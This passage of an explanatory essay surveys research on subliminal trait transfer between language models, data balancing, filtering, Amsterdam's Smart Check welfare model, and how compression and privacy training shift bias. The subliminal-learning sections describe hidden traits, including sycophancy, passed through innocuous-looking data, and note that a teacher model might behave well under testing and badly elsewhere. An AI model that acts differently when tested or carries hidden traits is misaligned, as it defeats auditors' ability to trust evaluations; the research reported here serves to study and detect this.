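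A fondness for owls is not bias in the sense of unfair treatment, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their traits were simple. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found that a teacher's preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice tests passed to students in seven of eight models, although the shift ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that social stereotypes can also pass from one model to another through filtered, harmless-looking text.

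### Why the starting model matters

The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student were based on different models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model. This suggests that the numbers contain no general code for "owl" that any model could learn.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. If a student starts from the same internal settings as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's settings towards the teacher's.

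A toy model with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, shows how training on a teacher model's output can transfer a trait that the output doesn't mention. The model outputs *a* + *b*, and *b* is the strength of its liking for owls. The teacher and student both start with *a* and *b* at 0. An instruction to like owls raises the teacher's *b* to 1, so its output also rises to 1. The student is then trained to output 1, without any information about owls. Because *a* and *b* affect the output equally, training raises both to 0.5, which gives the student half the teacher's liking for owls.

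| Model | *a* | *b* | Number produced | Liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Student from the same original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Student from a different original | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The last row shows a student that calculates its number as *a* − *b*. It learns to produce the same 1, but doing so lowers *b*, so it ends up disliking owls. Real models have billions of settings, and the theorem does not predict how much of a particular trait will pass to the student.

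Traits can pass between models that are not identical. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had built both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026) therefore says that transfer requires the two models to have the same base model or base models that behave alike.

### How fragile the effect is

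In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes on traits. LoRA is a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained the entire model.

The effect also depended on the text before the test question. Qwen2.5's prompts normally start with a short text identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. With this text in place, a student model was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the same text preceded the test question and in 12.9% when it was left out, which is not far above the 8.9% for the model without this training.

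*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, challenged the finding about LoRA. Its experiments varied how much each training step changes the model and how many examples the student receives. With suitable settings, students acquired the trait whatever the size of the LoRA addition, and when the whole model was trained. Small additions needed about 10,000 examples, while training the whole model needed up to a million for a comparable effect.

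Forty passes through 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes through 25,800, so repeating examples was a poor substitute for adding new ones. This fits an explanation by Schrodi and others, who traced the trait to rare points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would produce different next numbers. A cat-loving teacher might output a 7 where an owl-loving one would output a 4. Each of these numbers looks random to a reader, but many of them together favour one preference over the others. When Schrodi and others excluded these points from training, the effect disappeared.

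Researchers disagree about when student models learn a teacher model's trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found evidence that the data can contain the trait even when the students don't learn it. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models barely changed after training on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal, yet the researchers could usually identify the animal from the same datasets. When they altered the training method, the Llama students acquired the preference too. A developer who trains one student and sees no effect therefore cannot conclude that the dataset is harmless for every other use.

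### Faithful paraphrases

Number sequences are unusual training data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary English sentences, with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They had a teacher with a preference for a particular animal paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. They also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal.

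They then repeated the experiment with sentences that *insulted* the teacher's favourite animal, such as one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often a student chose its teacher's favourite than did a student whose teacher had no preference.

| Teacher's favourite | Paraphrases of unrelated sentences | Paraphrases of insults to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
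| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not statistically significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

A student could thus come to like dolphins more by training on thousands of insults to them. Insults paraphrased by a neutral teacher did not significantly change the student's preference, so frequent mentions of the animal were not the cause. A few paraphrases softened the insult, but Gisler and colleagues inspected the ones another model had flagged and found only seven such cases for dolphins, or 0.3% of the checked paraphrases.

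The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and no human checked the full set of paraphrases. Even so, this is a harder case for content checks than the numbers are, because an auditor who read the insults would conclude that they discourage a liking for dolphins. The experiment did not test different models as teacher and student, so it does not show whether such transfer needs a shared base model.

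### Selected preference data

Training data can sometimes pass on a hidden pattern even between models that don't share a base model. Developers often train models on *preference data*, in which each record contains a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues wrote no new text. They selected a subset of ordinary preference data based on which pairs of answers a model would judge differently if given a certain instruction. Models trained on such subsets acquired specific preferences, took on a different persona or answered in a language that did not appear in the data. The same subset worked on models with different designs, which the researchers attribute to a mathematical structure that language models share.

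Hu and colleagues tested this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. They used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to select 25,000 pairs from a public collection of 740,000. They then trained that model and four unrelated ones on the selected pairs, which increased sycophancy more than a random selection did.

This resembles the textbooks more than the number sequences. Every pair was already in the collection, and a reader could approve each of them. The pattern came from choosing about 3% of the pairs, just as a history book can give a lopsided picture of the past by choosing among true events. Unlike with the textbooks, nobody has a simple list of words to count in the selected pairs.

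### Inspection with the help of a model

A pattern that people cannot read may still be detectable by other means. Because the teacher's numbers depend on its instruction, Hu and colleagues searched for an instruction that would make the numbers in a dataset as probable as possible under the original model, then had the model put the result into words. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Seven other search methods never named it. In one of these, a recent OpenAI model was given examples of the data and proposed instructions, and its best suggestion for the cat-loving teacher described "a strict numeric puzzle solver".

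The successful method also worked on the selected preference data for almost all the models. It is most informative when a dataset has one dominant hidden trait, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on datasets that researchers had built to contain one. The recovered text can also include invented material, such as an irrelevant remark on carbohydrates in the instruction recovered from one dataset about flattery.

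*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identifies and prevents the transfer of such traits without making the student model worse at its task. In its experiments, animal preferences passed from teacher to student through eight new kinds of task, including summarizing news stories.

These methods weaken the claim that nobody can find such patterns, but they support a narrower objection to the premise about inspection. In the number experiments, the auditor had to analyse the data with a model, not just read it, and in Hu and colleagues' basic method this was the model that had produced the numbers.

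### What records of origin can add

A record of where data came from gives an auditor something to test other than the text. For a dataset written by a model, the record would name that model, its base model and the instructions it had received. The auditor could then check whether the student model shares that base, and could also question the teacher directly. Asking the teacher for its favourite animal is much easier than looking for signs of a preference for owls in 10,000 number sequences. Gisler and colleagues suggest this combination of tracking data and testing the model that generated it, and *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* likewise argues that safety tests may need to examine the origins of models and data.

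For selected data, the useful record would describe the original collection and the rule for choosing from it, since knowing who wrote each answer doesn't explain how the answers were selected. An auditor with access to the original collection could draw a random subset of the same size, train one model on that subset and another on the selected data, and compare the results.

A list of the textbooks' subjects, countries and publishers would help explain the imbalance by showing, for example, whether a collection is mainly political history. But measuring the imbalance still requires counting, and deciding which part of it is unfair requires a view of what the books ought to cover.

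An auditor cannot tell from records which trait to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences among 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that when a student's liking for the teacher's favourite rose, its liking for similar things tended to rise too. Its liking for some of those similar things often rose more than its liking for the favourite. An auditor who knows the teacher's instruction and checks the student only for that trait could therefore miss the largest change. Cloud and colleagues add that a teacher might behave well during tests and badly elsewhere, so questioning it could give false reassurance.

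Many datasets also lack such records. A company that collects text from the web may not know which pages a model wrote, let alone which model or under what instructions. The company can still test its trained model for more than the traits it already suspects.

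## Balancing and filtering the data

When an auditor finds an unwanted pattern in a dataset, the obvious response is to change the data until the pattern disappears. The third premise is that this removes the problem without creating another. Researchers can test this premise directly by training the same kind of model on the data before and after the change.

### Joint balancing

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 past applicants. Recruiters hired 300 of the 600 men (50%) and 100 of the 400 women (25%). Adding records of women with the same 25% hiring rate would equalize the number of men and women but not their hiring rates. *Joint balancing* changes the weight of each combination of sex and hiring outcome until the two are unrelated.

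Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the general formula. If *P* is the original distribution of the data, *X* the features, *Y* the outcome and *Z* the protected attribute, the balanced distribution *Q* is

*Q*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *P*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) × *P*(*Y*)*P*(*Z*) / *P*(*Y*, *Z*).

The fraction at the end is a weight. Its numerator is how common a combination of sex and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and its denominator is how common the combination actually is. In the example, 40% of applicants were hired, 40% are women and 10% are women who were hired, so each hired woman has a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6.

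| Group | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Men, rejected | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Women, hired | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Women, rejected | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |

In the weighted data, the hiring rate is 40% for both men (240/600) and women (160/400). A developer can apply the weights during training, repeat records from rare combinations, or discard records from common ones. Discarding records is simple, but it tends to increase variance because the model has fewer examples.

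The weights do not correct any individual decision. If recruiters turned down 60 women who deserved the job, those women remain in the data as rejections, and the women who were hired count for more.

### Balanced photographs, unbalanced outputs

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing prevents *bias amplification*, which occurs when a model's outputs are more strongly linked to a protected attribute than its training data are. In their example from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with actions, women were shown cooking twice as often as men, but trained models predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

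To measure such links across all labels at once, the researchers trained a second model, called an attacker, to guess the gender of the person in a photograph without access to the photograph. *Dataset leakage* is the attacker's success rate given only the correct labels, such as "cooking". *Model leakage* is its success rate given the outputs of a model trained to predict those labels. The attackers' data had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

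A trained model makes mistakes, and random mistakes would make gender harder to guess. The researchers therefore added random errors to the correct labels until these were as inaccurate as the model's outputs. With λ for leakage and *a* for accuracy, amplification is

Δ = λ_model(*a*) − λ_dataset(*a*).

The researchers then discarded photographs from imSitu until each label occurred about equally often with men and women, which reduced the training set from 24,301 images to 14,684. They did the same with COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for objects.

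| Correct guesses of gender | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced | COCO, original | COCO, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From correct labels | 68.3% | 54.0% | 67.7% | 53.2% |
| From labels with random errors added | 56.5% | 53.2% | 60.5% | 52.9% |
| From the model's outputs | 76.9% | 74.8% | 70.5% | 63.2% |
| Amplification (points) | 20.5 | 21.6 | 9.9 | 10.4 |

As intended, gender was hard to guess from the labels after balancing. But an attacker could still guess it correctly from the imSitu model's outputs 75% of the time, and amplification increased slightly. Balancing helped more in COCO, where gender became harder to guess from the outputs, although amplification did not fall.

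Part of the amplification may come from how the researchers measured it. The attacker on the model received a numerical score for every label, while the attacker on the dataset received only yes-or-no labels, which contain less detail. Leakage is also not unfair in itself, since a photo library's labels can reveal who is a woman without harming anyone. The result matters because it shows that a model can still connect an outcome with gender after a developer removes that connection from the labels.

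### Children in the kitchen

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on things in the photographs that nobody had labelled. Children, for example, may often appear in cooking scenes, and they appear more often with women than with men. An invented dataset shows how this could defeat balancing:

| Photographs | Total | With children |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 60 |
| Women doing something else | 100 | 30 |
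| Men cooking | 100 | 20 |
| Men doing something else | 100 | 10 |

In the 400 photographs, gender and cooking are perfectly balanced. A crude model that predicts "cooking" whenever it detects a child classifies 240 photographs correctly, compared with 200 by guessing. But it labels 90 women and 30 men as cooking.

The developer could label children and balance them too, but the model might then use clothing, posture or the room, and COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

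Removing people from the photographs was not a good solution either. When the researchers blacked out faces in imSitu, amplification fell only from 20.5 to 19.8 points. Blacking out a box around each person reduced it to 10.1 but also cut the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100, from 40 to 23.

Changing the training method worked better. In *adversarial training*, a critic tries to predict gender from the main model's internal representation of each photograph. The main model learns to minimise

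(error on its own task) − λ × (error of the critic),

where λ here is a number that sets how much the second part matters. The main model therefore improves its score by getting the label right and by making gender hard for the critic to predict. This reduced amplification by 53% to 67%, at a cost of 1.2 to 2.2 points of accuracy.

Amplification was lowest when the researchers combined adversarial training with balanced data, at 4.6 points in imSitu and 2.5 in COCO, though accuracy fell further. Balancing was thus useful in combination with adversarial training, but adversarial training changes the objective, which lies outside data governance.

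### When balancing works

Schrouff and colleagues tried to work out which cases balancing can fix. They drew causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and built a test for each.

In their simplest test, a model had to decide whether the handwritten digit in a picture was smaller or larger than 5. The researchers added red or blue noise to the top of each picture and paired one colour with one size in most of the training data. They then tested the model on pictures in which colour and size were unrelated, and recorded its accuracy on the combination of colour and size it classified least accurately.

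| Test | Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accidental link | Unbalanced | 72% | 38% |
| One accidental link | Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| A second, hidden factor | Balanced | 65% | 56% |
| Entangled signals | Balanced | 67% | 0% |
| An outcome that depends on the features | Balanced | 58% | 40% |

When the data contained only one accidental link, balancing worked very well. The researchers could no longer recover the colour from the model's internal representation, which suggests the model had not learned it.

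In another test, the researchers added a green cross to the top left or top right of each picture. The cross's position was correlated with both the colour and the size of the digit, but they balanced the data only for colour and size. The model could still use the cross to make predictions, much as an image model could use the presence of children to predict cooking.

Balancing failed completely when the signals were *entangled*, meaning that one feature depended on both the outcome and the unwanted factor. Here the noise had one colour if the digit was large or a hidden switch was on, and another colour if the digit was small and the switch was off. Even if large and small digits are equally common with the switch on and off, the second colour occurs only with small digits. Colour therefore still helps the model predict digit size, and no reweighting of digit size against the switch can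 change that. In the group with the worst results, the model got nearly every picture wrong.

In the last test, a model had to predict from the text of Amazon reviews whether readers had found them helpful. The researchers attached nonsense endings to common words and linked one ending to helpful reviews. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%. However, the jointly balanced model was right only 57% of the time on its own training distribution, compared with 66% for a model trained on data with equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful reviews. The difficulty is that readers' votes depend on the text, whereas the shape of a digit depends on which digit it is. When an outcome has several causes, balancing by that outcome can create a link between previously unrelated causes.

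Hiring has the same structure, because recruiters decide after reading an application. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women are skilled, and recruiters favour men at both levels of skill. They hire 70 men and 30 women. Joint balancing brings both rates to 50%, but it does not treat equally skilled people equally:

| Applicants | Hired in the original data | Hired in the balanced data |
|---|---|---|
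| Skilled men | 90% | 79% |
| Skilled women | 50% | 70% |
| Unskilled men | 50% | 30% |
| Unskilled women | 10% | 21% |

In the balanced data, the recruiters' preference for men is smaller but still present at each level of skill. The balanced data also show 60% of the women but only 40% of the men as skilled, a pattern that was not present among the applicants. An auditor who checked only the overall hiring rates would miss both problems.

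Balancing can also interfere with later corrections, such as a training penalty for predictions that vary with the protected attribute. In the review test, Schrouff and colleagues found that this penalty worked better on the original data than on the balanced data. Balancing had linked useful parts of the text to the nonsense endings, so the penalty discouraged the model from using either. The same approach markedly improved worst-group accuracy when signals were entangled, but reduced it to chance when there was a second factor.

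The researchers also tried a more realistic task, detecting blond hair in photographs of celebrities. About half of the women in the data were blond, but only 7% of the men were. Balancing the data raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 31% to 67% and overall accuracy from 79% to 84%. A developer would be right to use balancing, but a large gap remained, which the researchers suspect was due to another factor they had not balanced.

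Developers rarely know the graph for a real dataset, and the records alone may fit several graphs, as with the lender whose data could reflect either profiling or wealth. A developer who sees that balancing has failed can try other corrections and use the results to narrow down the cause, as the researchers did with the celebrities. But this requires training and testing models as well as checking the data.

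### Balancing a billion captions

The natural answer to a hidden factor is to balance more factors. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *CLIP the Bias* on models that learn to match images with captions. They trained more than 150 such models, each on a billion image-text pairs, and looked for two problems: a general tendency to prefer "man" or "woman" as the description of an image that gave no evidence of either, and an association between gender and particular occupations.

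Balancing gender and occupation in the data reduced both kinds of bias. However, the researchers worried that a model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, which are associated with men elsewhere in the data. They therefore asked a language model for possible proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase", and also removed the correlations between gender and these proxies.

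Adding the extra requirements further reduced the general preference for one gender but weakened the improvement for occupations. The researchers think the new requirements conflicted with the original ones, since no set of weights could satisfy them all. A developer who keeps adding factors may therefore lose some of the benefit of balancing the first ones.

Using balanced data in the last 10% of training had a large effect on the general preference, so a developer could fix much of it late and with little effort. Associations with occupations instead changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, whether that data came first or last.

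Balancing tended to make the models better at classifying images and worse at finding the right caption for an image. But both abilities improved slightly when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues combined balancing with a newer type of model and a filter for poorly matched captions. They conclude that balancing helps but is not enough for fair behaviour in later uses.

More recent work has not found a general solution. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) measured bias amplification in 13 image-captioning models, in both directions. All 13 showed less bias than the reference captions when predicting objects or activities from a person's gender, but eight showed more bias when predicting gender from the objects or activities. A correction method called Equalizer improved the predictions of gender but worsened those of objects. A developer who measured only one direction could therefore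 mistake a shift in bias for a reduction.

*Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, discusses how many women a training set should contain for a model to match official employment figures. Using the same percentage as the official figures is not enough, and the paper finds no training method that produces the desired result. It cites 2022 research reporting that models amplify bias mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than what the model should predict. If so, the right balance depends partly on the task and the model, and nobody can calculate it from the data alone.

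### What filters remove

Filtering deletes records instead of reweighting them. Developers often use it to remove pornography, insults or violence, which can be worthwhile whatever the effect on bias. But a filter may delete more material about one group than another.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a huge collection of English web pages for training language models. C4's creators removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, including "sex". The list came from a project to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

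| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

A model trained on tweets assigned each page to a variety, so these categories are rough. The filter also often removed the wrong pages. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, while others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

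After filtering, only 0.07% of the pages were in African American English. The removal rates imply that the share was only about 0.11% before the word list removed any pages, so most of the shortage already existed. Dropping the word list would restore some of the missing pages, but African American English would still be very rare.

Removing bad words did not make descriptions of different groups equal. In the filtered collection, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". A model pretrained on C4 showed a similar preference when it had to choose between people from the two groups. The gap in positive words was smaller in pages from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, which suggests that choosing sources more carefully might help. But the researchers did not show that the text caused the model's preference, and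 they doubted that choosing sources could control many biases at once.

Filters that don't use word lists can also have such effects. *BLOOM* (2022), a paper on an openly available multilingual language model, describes a project that treated links from the forum Reddit as a sign of quality. Models trained on the resulting text prioritized American views. Another project used a model to check that captions matched their images, and the filter passed on and worsened that model's biases.

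OpenAI found a similar problem while preparing DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two versions of an earlier generator, one trained on all the images and one trained on those left after filtering out sexual and violent ones. When prompted with "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost exclusively men.

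The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men and that the filter itself might be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave similar explanations. If both words had been equally common, filtering would have left 86 captions with "woman" for every 94 with "man". This change is too small to turn a mixed set of executives into an almost entirely male one. Either the filter affected some subjects much more than others, or the model amplified the difference.

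OpenAI repaired the damage by changing the data again. It trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the image's weight. An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection got a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, because the filter had made images like it too rare. The frequencies of "woman" and "man" returned to within about 1% of their original values, and the model's outputs again resembled those of the unfiltered version.

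This is good evidence that careful data work can correct a problem that data work has caused. OpenAI could check the repair because it had the unfiltered collection to compare with. But it aimed only to undo the filter's effect. The model trained on the unfiltered data already produced too few images of women as chief executives, and restoring the original balance did not correct that.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

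Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that affected real welfare applicants. The city wanted it to select which applications its investigators should examine. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, so a mistaken one burdens the applicant. The city hoped Smart Check would select fewer people, find more errors and be less biased than its caseworkers.

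Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained the model and results from its tests. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the experiment, and Lighthouse Reports published the supporting analysis.

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and obvious proxies such as postcodes. The city also dropped age after objections from its Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates. It judged fairness by comparing the percentage of applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

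In 2022 the city tested the model on earlier applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. Although nationality had been left out, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality and outcome. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation, and to applicants without one whose applications had not. It gave the rest less weight. In a new test, the gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared.

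Lighthouse Reports found, however, that the model had already flagged full-time parents more often than others among people whose applications needed no investigation, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, had warned that balancing by migration background might still leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

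The city still had reason for optimism. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry on Smart Check, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

| Comparison | More often wrongly flagged by caseworkers | By the first model | By the reweighted model in the pilot |
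|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| Dutch and other nationals | Dutch nationals | Other nationals, by 30% | Dutch nationals |

The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged different groups. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The model probably flagged people too readily because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. This mix of training cases does not explain why the bias reversed.

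The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, wrongly flagging fewer people, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, which affects how well anyone could compare the two methods.

The city had some reason to call the evidence on bias inconclusive. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The journalists' analysis also depended on calculations that the city ran for them because of privacy law, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

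The pilot therefore does not prove that reweighting caused the new bias. It shows that a correction that works on last year's applications may not work on this year's, and that even 1,600 cases may be too few to tell whether it does. To be more certain, a city has to keep testing the model on applicants it may be treating unfairly.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official responsible for social affairs, stopped the city's pilot because the city could not be sure that it would prevent discrimination. Some of the project's staff had wanted another year to improve the model. The city had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, who had more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals in the city's own tests.

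## Choices made after the data are fixed

If later stages add no unfairness, two models trained on the same records should show similar disparities between groups. Researchers have tested this by keeping the dataset fixed and varying other choices, such as the size of the finished model or the number of training steps. Their results count against the fourth premise, although many of the effects also depend on some groups being rare in the data.

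### Why developers might change the model instead

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that resampling or reweighting a dataset works only if developers know in advance which features cause the harm and have complete labels for protected attributes and all their proxies. Large collections of images, video or text rarely meet either condition. Datasets use inconsistent categories for race, and people often find questions about it intrusive, so existing labels tend to be noisy or incomplete.

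If some bias always remains in the data, the harm depends partly on how the model is designed. Hooker compares training to building a house from a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. A model designed for high average accuracy, small size or strong privacy may be less accurate on rare cases. Changing the design could be cheaper than collecting and labelling more data. Hooker also warns that calling bias a dataset problem lets model designers leave it to somebody else.

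Hooker bases her argument on experiments with compression, privacy and training length. Later research has supported some of these findings better than others. She does not advise developers to neglect data, and her essay does not compare the costs of the two approaches.

### Compression

Developers shrink models to fit on phones and cheap computers. *Pruning* removes many of a model's adjustable numbers, and *quantization* stores each number with less precision. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Pruning 95% of these numbers reduced average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive rate (people wrongly called blond) rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

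Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs and blond women 14%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning sacrifices rare cases to preserve average performance. The absolute rates, calculated from their figures, are less one-sided:

| Error | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called blond by mistake | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond hair missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
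| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

The large relative increase for men amounts to less than half a percentage point, and the model's misses increased more for women. Overall error rose by about a quarter for both groups. Pruning added errors unevenly, but which group was affected more depends on the type of error.

Pruning an image model, which means removing some of its weights, can increase bias. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports a clear increase only when developers removed 95% to 99.5% of the weights, and only for some attributes.

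Recent studies find that compressing a language model changes its bias, but they differ on the direction. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found more stereotyping and unfairness but less toxic language. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 tests. Overall bias scores were about as likely to fall as to rise. Up to 21% of answers changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse, even where the overall score did not change significantly. Answers the original model was uncertain about changed 10% to 20% of the time, while confident answers rarely changed. Within the same model, bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others.

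*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found similar cancellation. After one kind of quantization, the preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 percentage points for men and fell by about 4 for women, so the overall change was near zero. Hooker's warning that averages hide the effects of compression on groups has therefore held up well, but the idea that the rarest groups generally lose most has not proved true of language models.

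Compression can also help auditors who lack labels for attributes such as sex or age. Hooker and colleagues compared the predictions of pruned and original models and collected the photographs on which the two disagreed. The original models were right on only about half of these, and rare attributes were over-represented among them. An auditor with limited time could start with those photographs.

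### Privacy noise

A trained model can reveal information about individuals in its training data. *Differential privacy* limits this risk by ensuring that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the likely result of training. If *M* is the training procedure, *d* and *d′* are datasets that differ in one record, and *R* is any set of possible results, then

Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*d′*) ∈ *R*] + δ.

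A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. To meet this condition, the usual training method computes each record's *gradient*, the change to the model that would best reduce the error on that record. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

Differentially private training clips each example's gradient and then adds noise, and both steps tend to hurt small groups. A model that has seen few examples of a group makes larger errors on them, which produce longer gradients. With a clipping limit of 1, a gradient of length 3 keeps a third of its influence, while one of length 12 keeps a twelfth. The noise also obscures the contribution of a few records more easily than that of many.

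In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that training with privacy protection can reduce accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones. They cut the number of handwritten eights in a set of training digits from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With protection, it recognised 77% of eights and 98% of twos. The protection shortens gradients and adds noise to them. With shortening alone, the model recognised 93% of eights, so most of the loss required both steps. They also found larger losses for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English, after making both rare in the training data.

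Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that repeating rare records, the obvious data repair, breaks the calculation behind the privacy guarantee. A person whose record appears ten times has more influence on the model than the calculation assumes. A data team that balances a dataset this way could therefore invalidate the protection another team has promised.

Later studies found the effect common but not universal. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that, on two datasets about people, minorities did not always lose more accuracy. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested six datasets in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. Privacy reduced overall accuracy on all six but significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on only four. The gap in AUC also widened on four, but not the same four. Tuning the training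 settings for the private model narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets, though repeated tuning itself leaks some private information.

*Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) also concludes that the result depends on the data. The theoretical analysis in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes the disparity to unequal group sizes, differences in how strong each group's features are, and gradient clipping, which shortens gradients that exceed a limit. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) addresses the effect of clipping by keeping that limit from falling too low, which improved accuracy for the worst-performing category.

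### Length of training

Hooker also cites evidence that models learn difficult and under-represented cases late. Developers often stop training early to save money or to prevent the model from memorising its examples, and this could leave some groups worse off.

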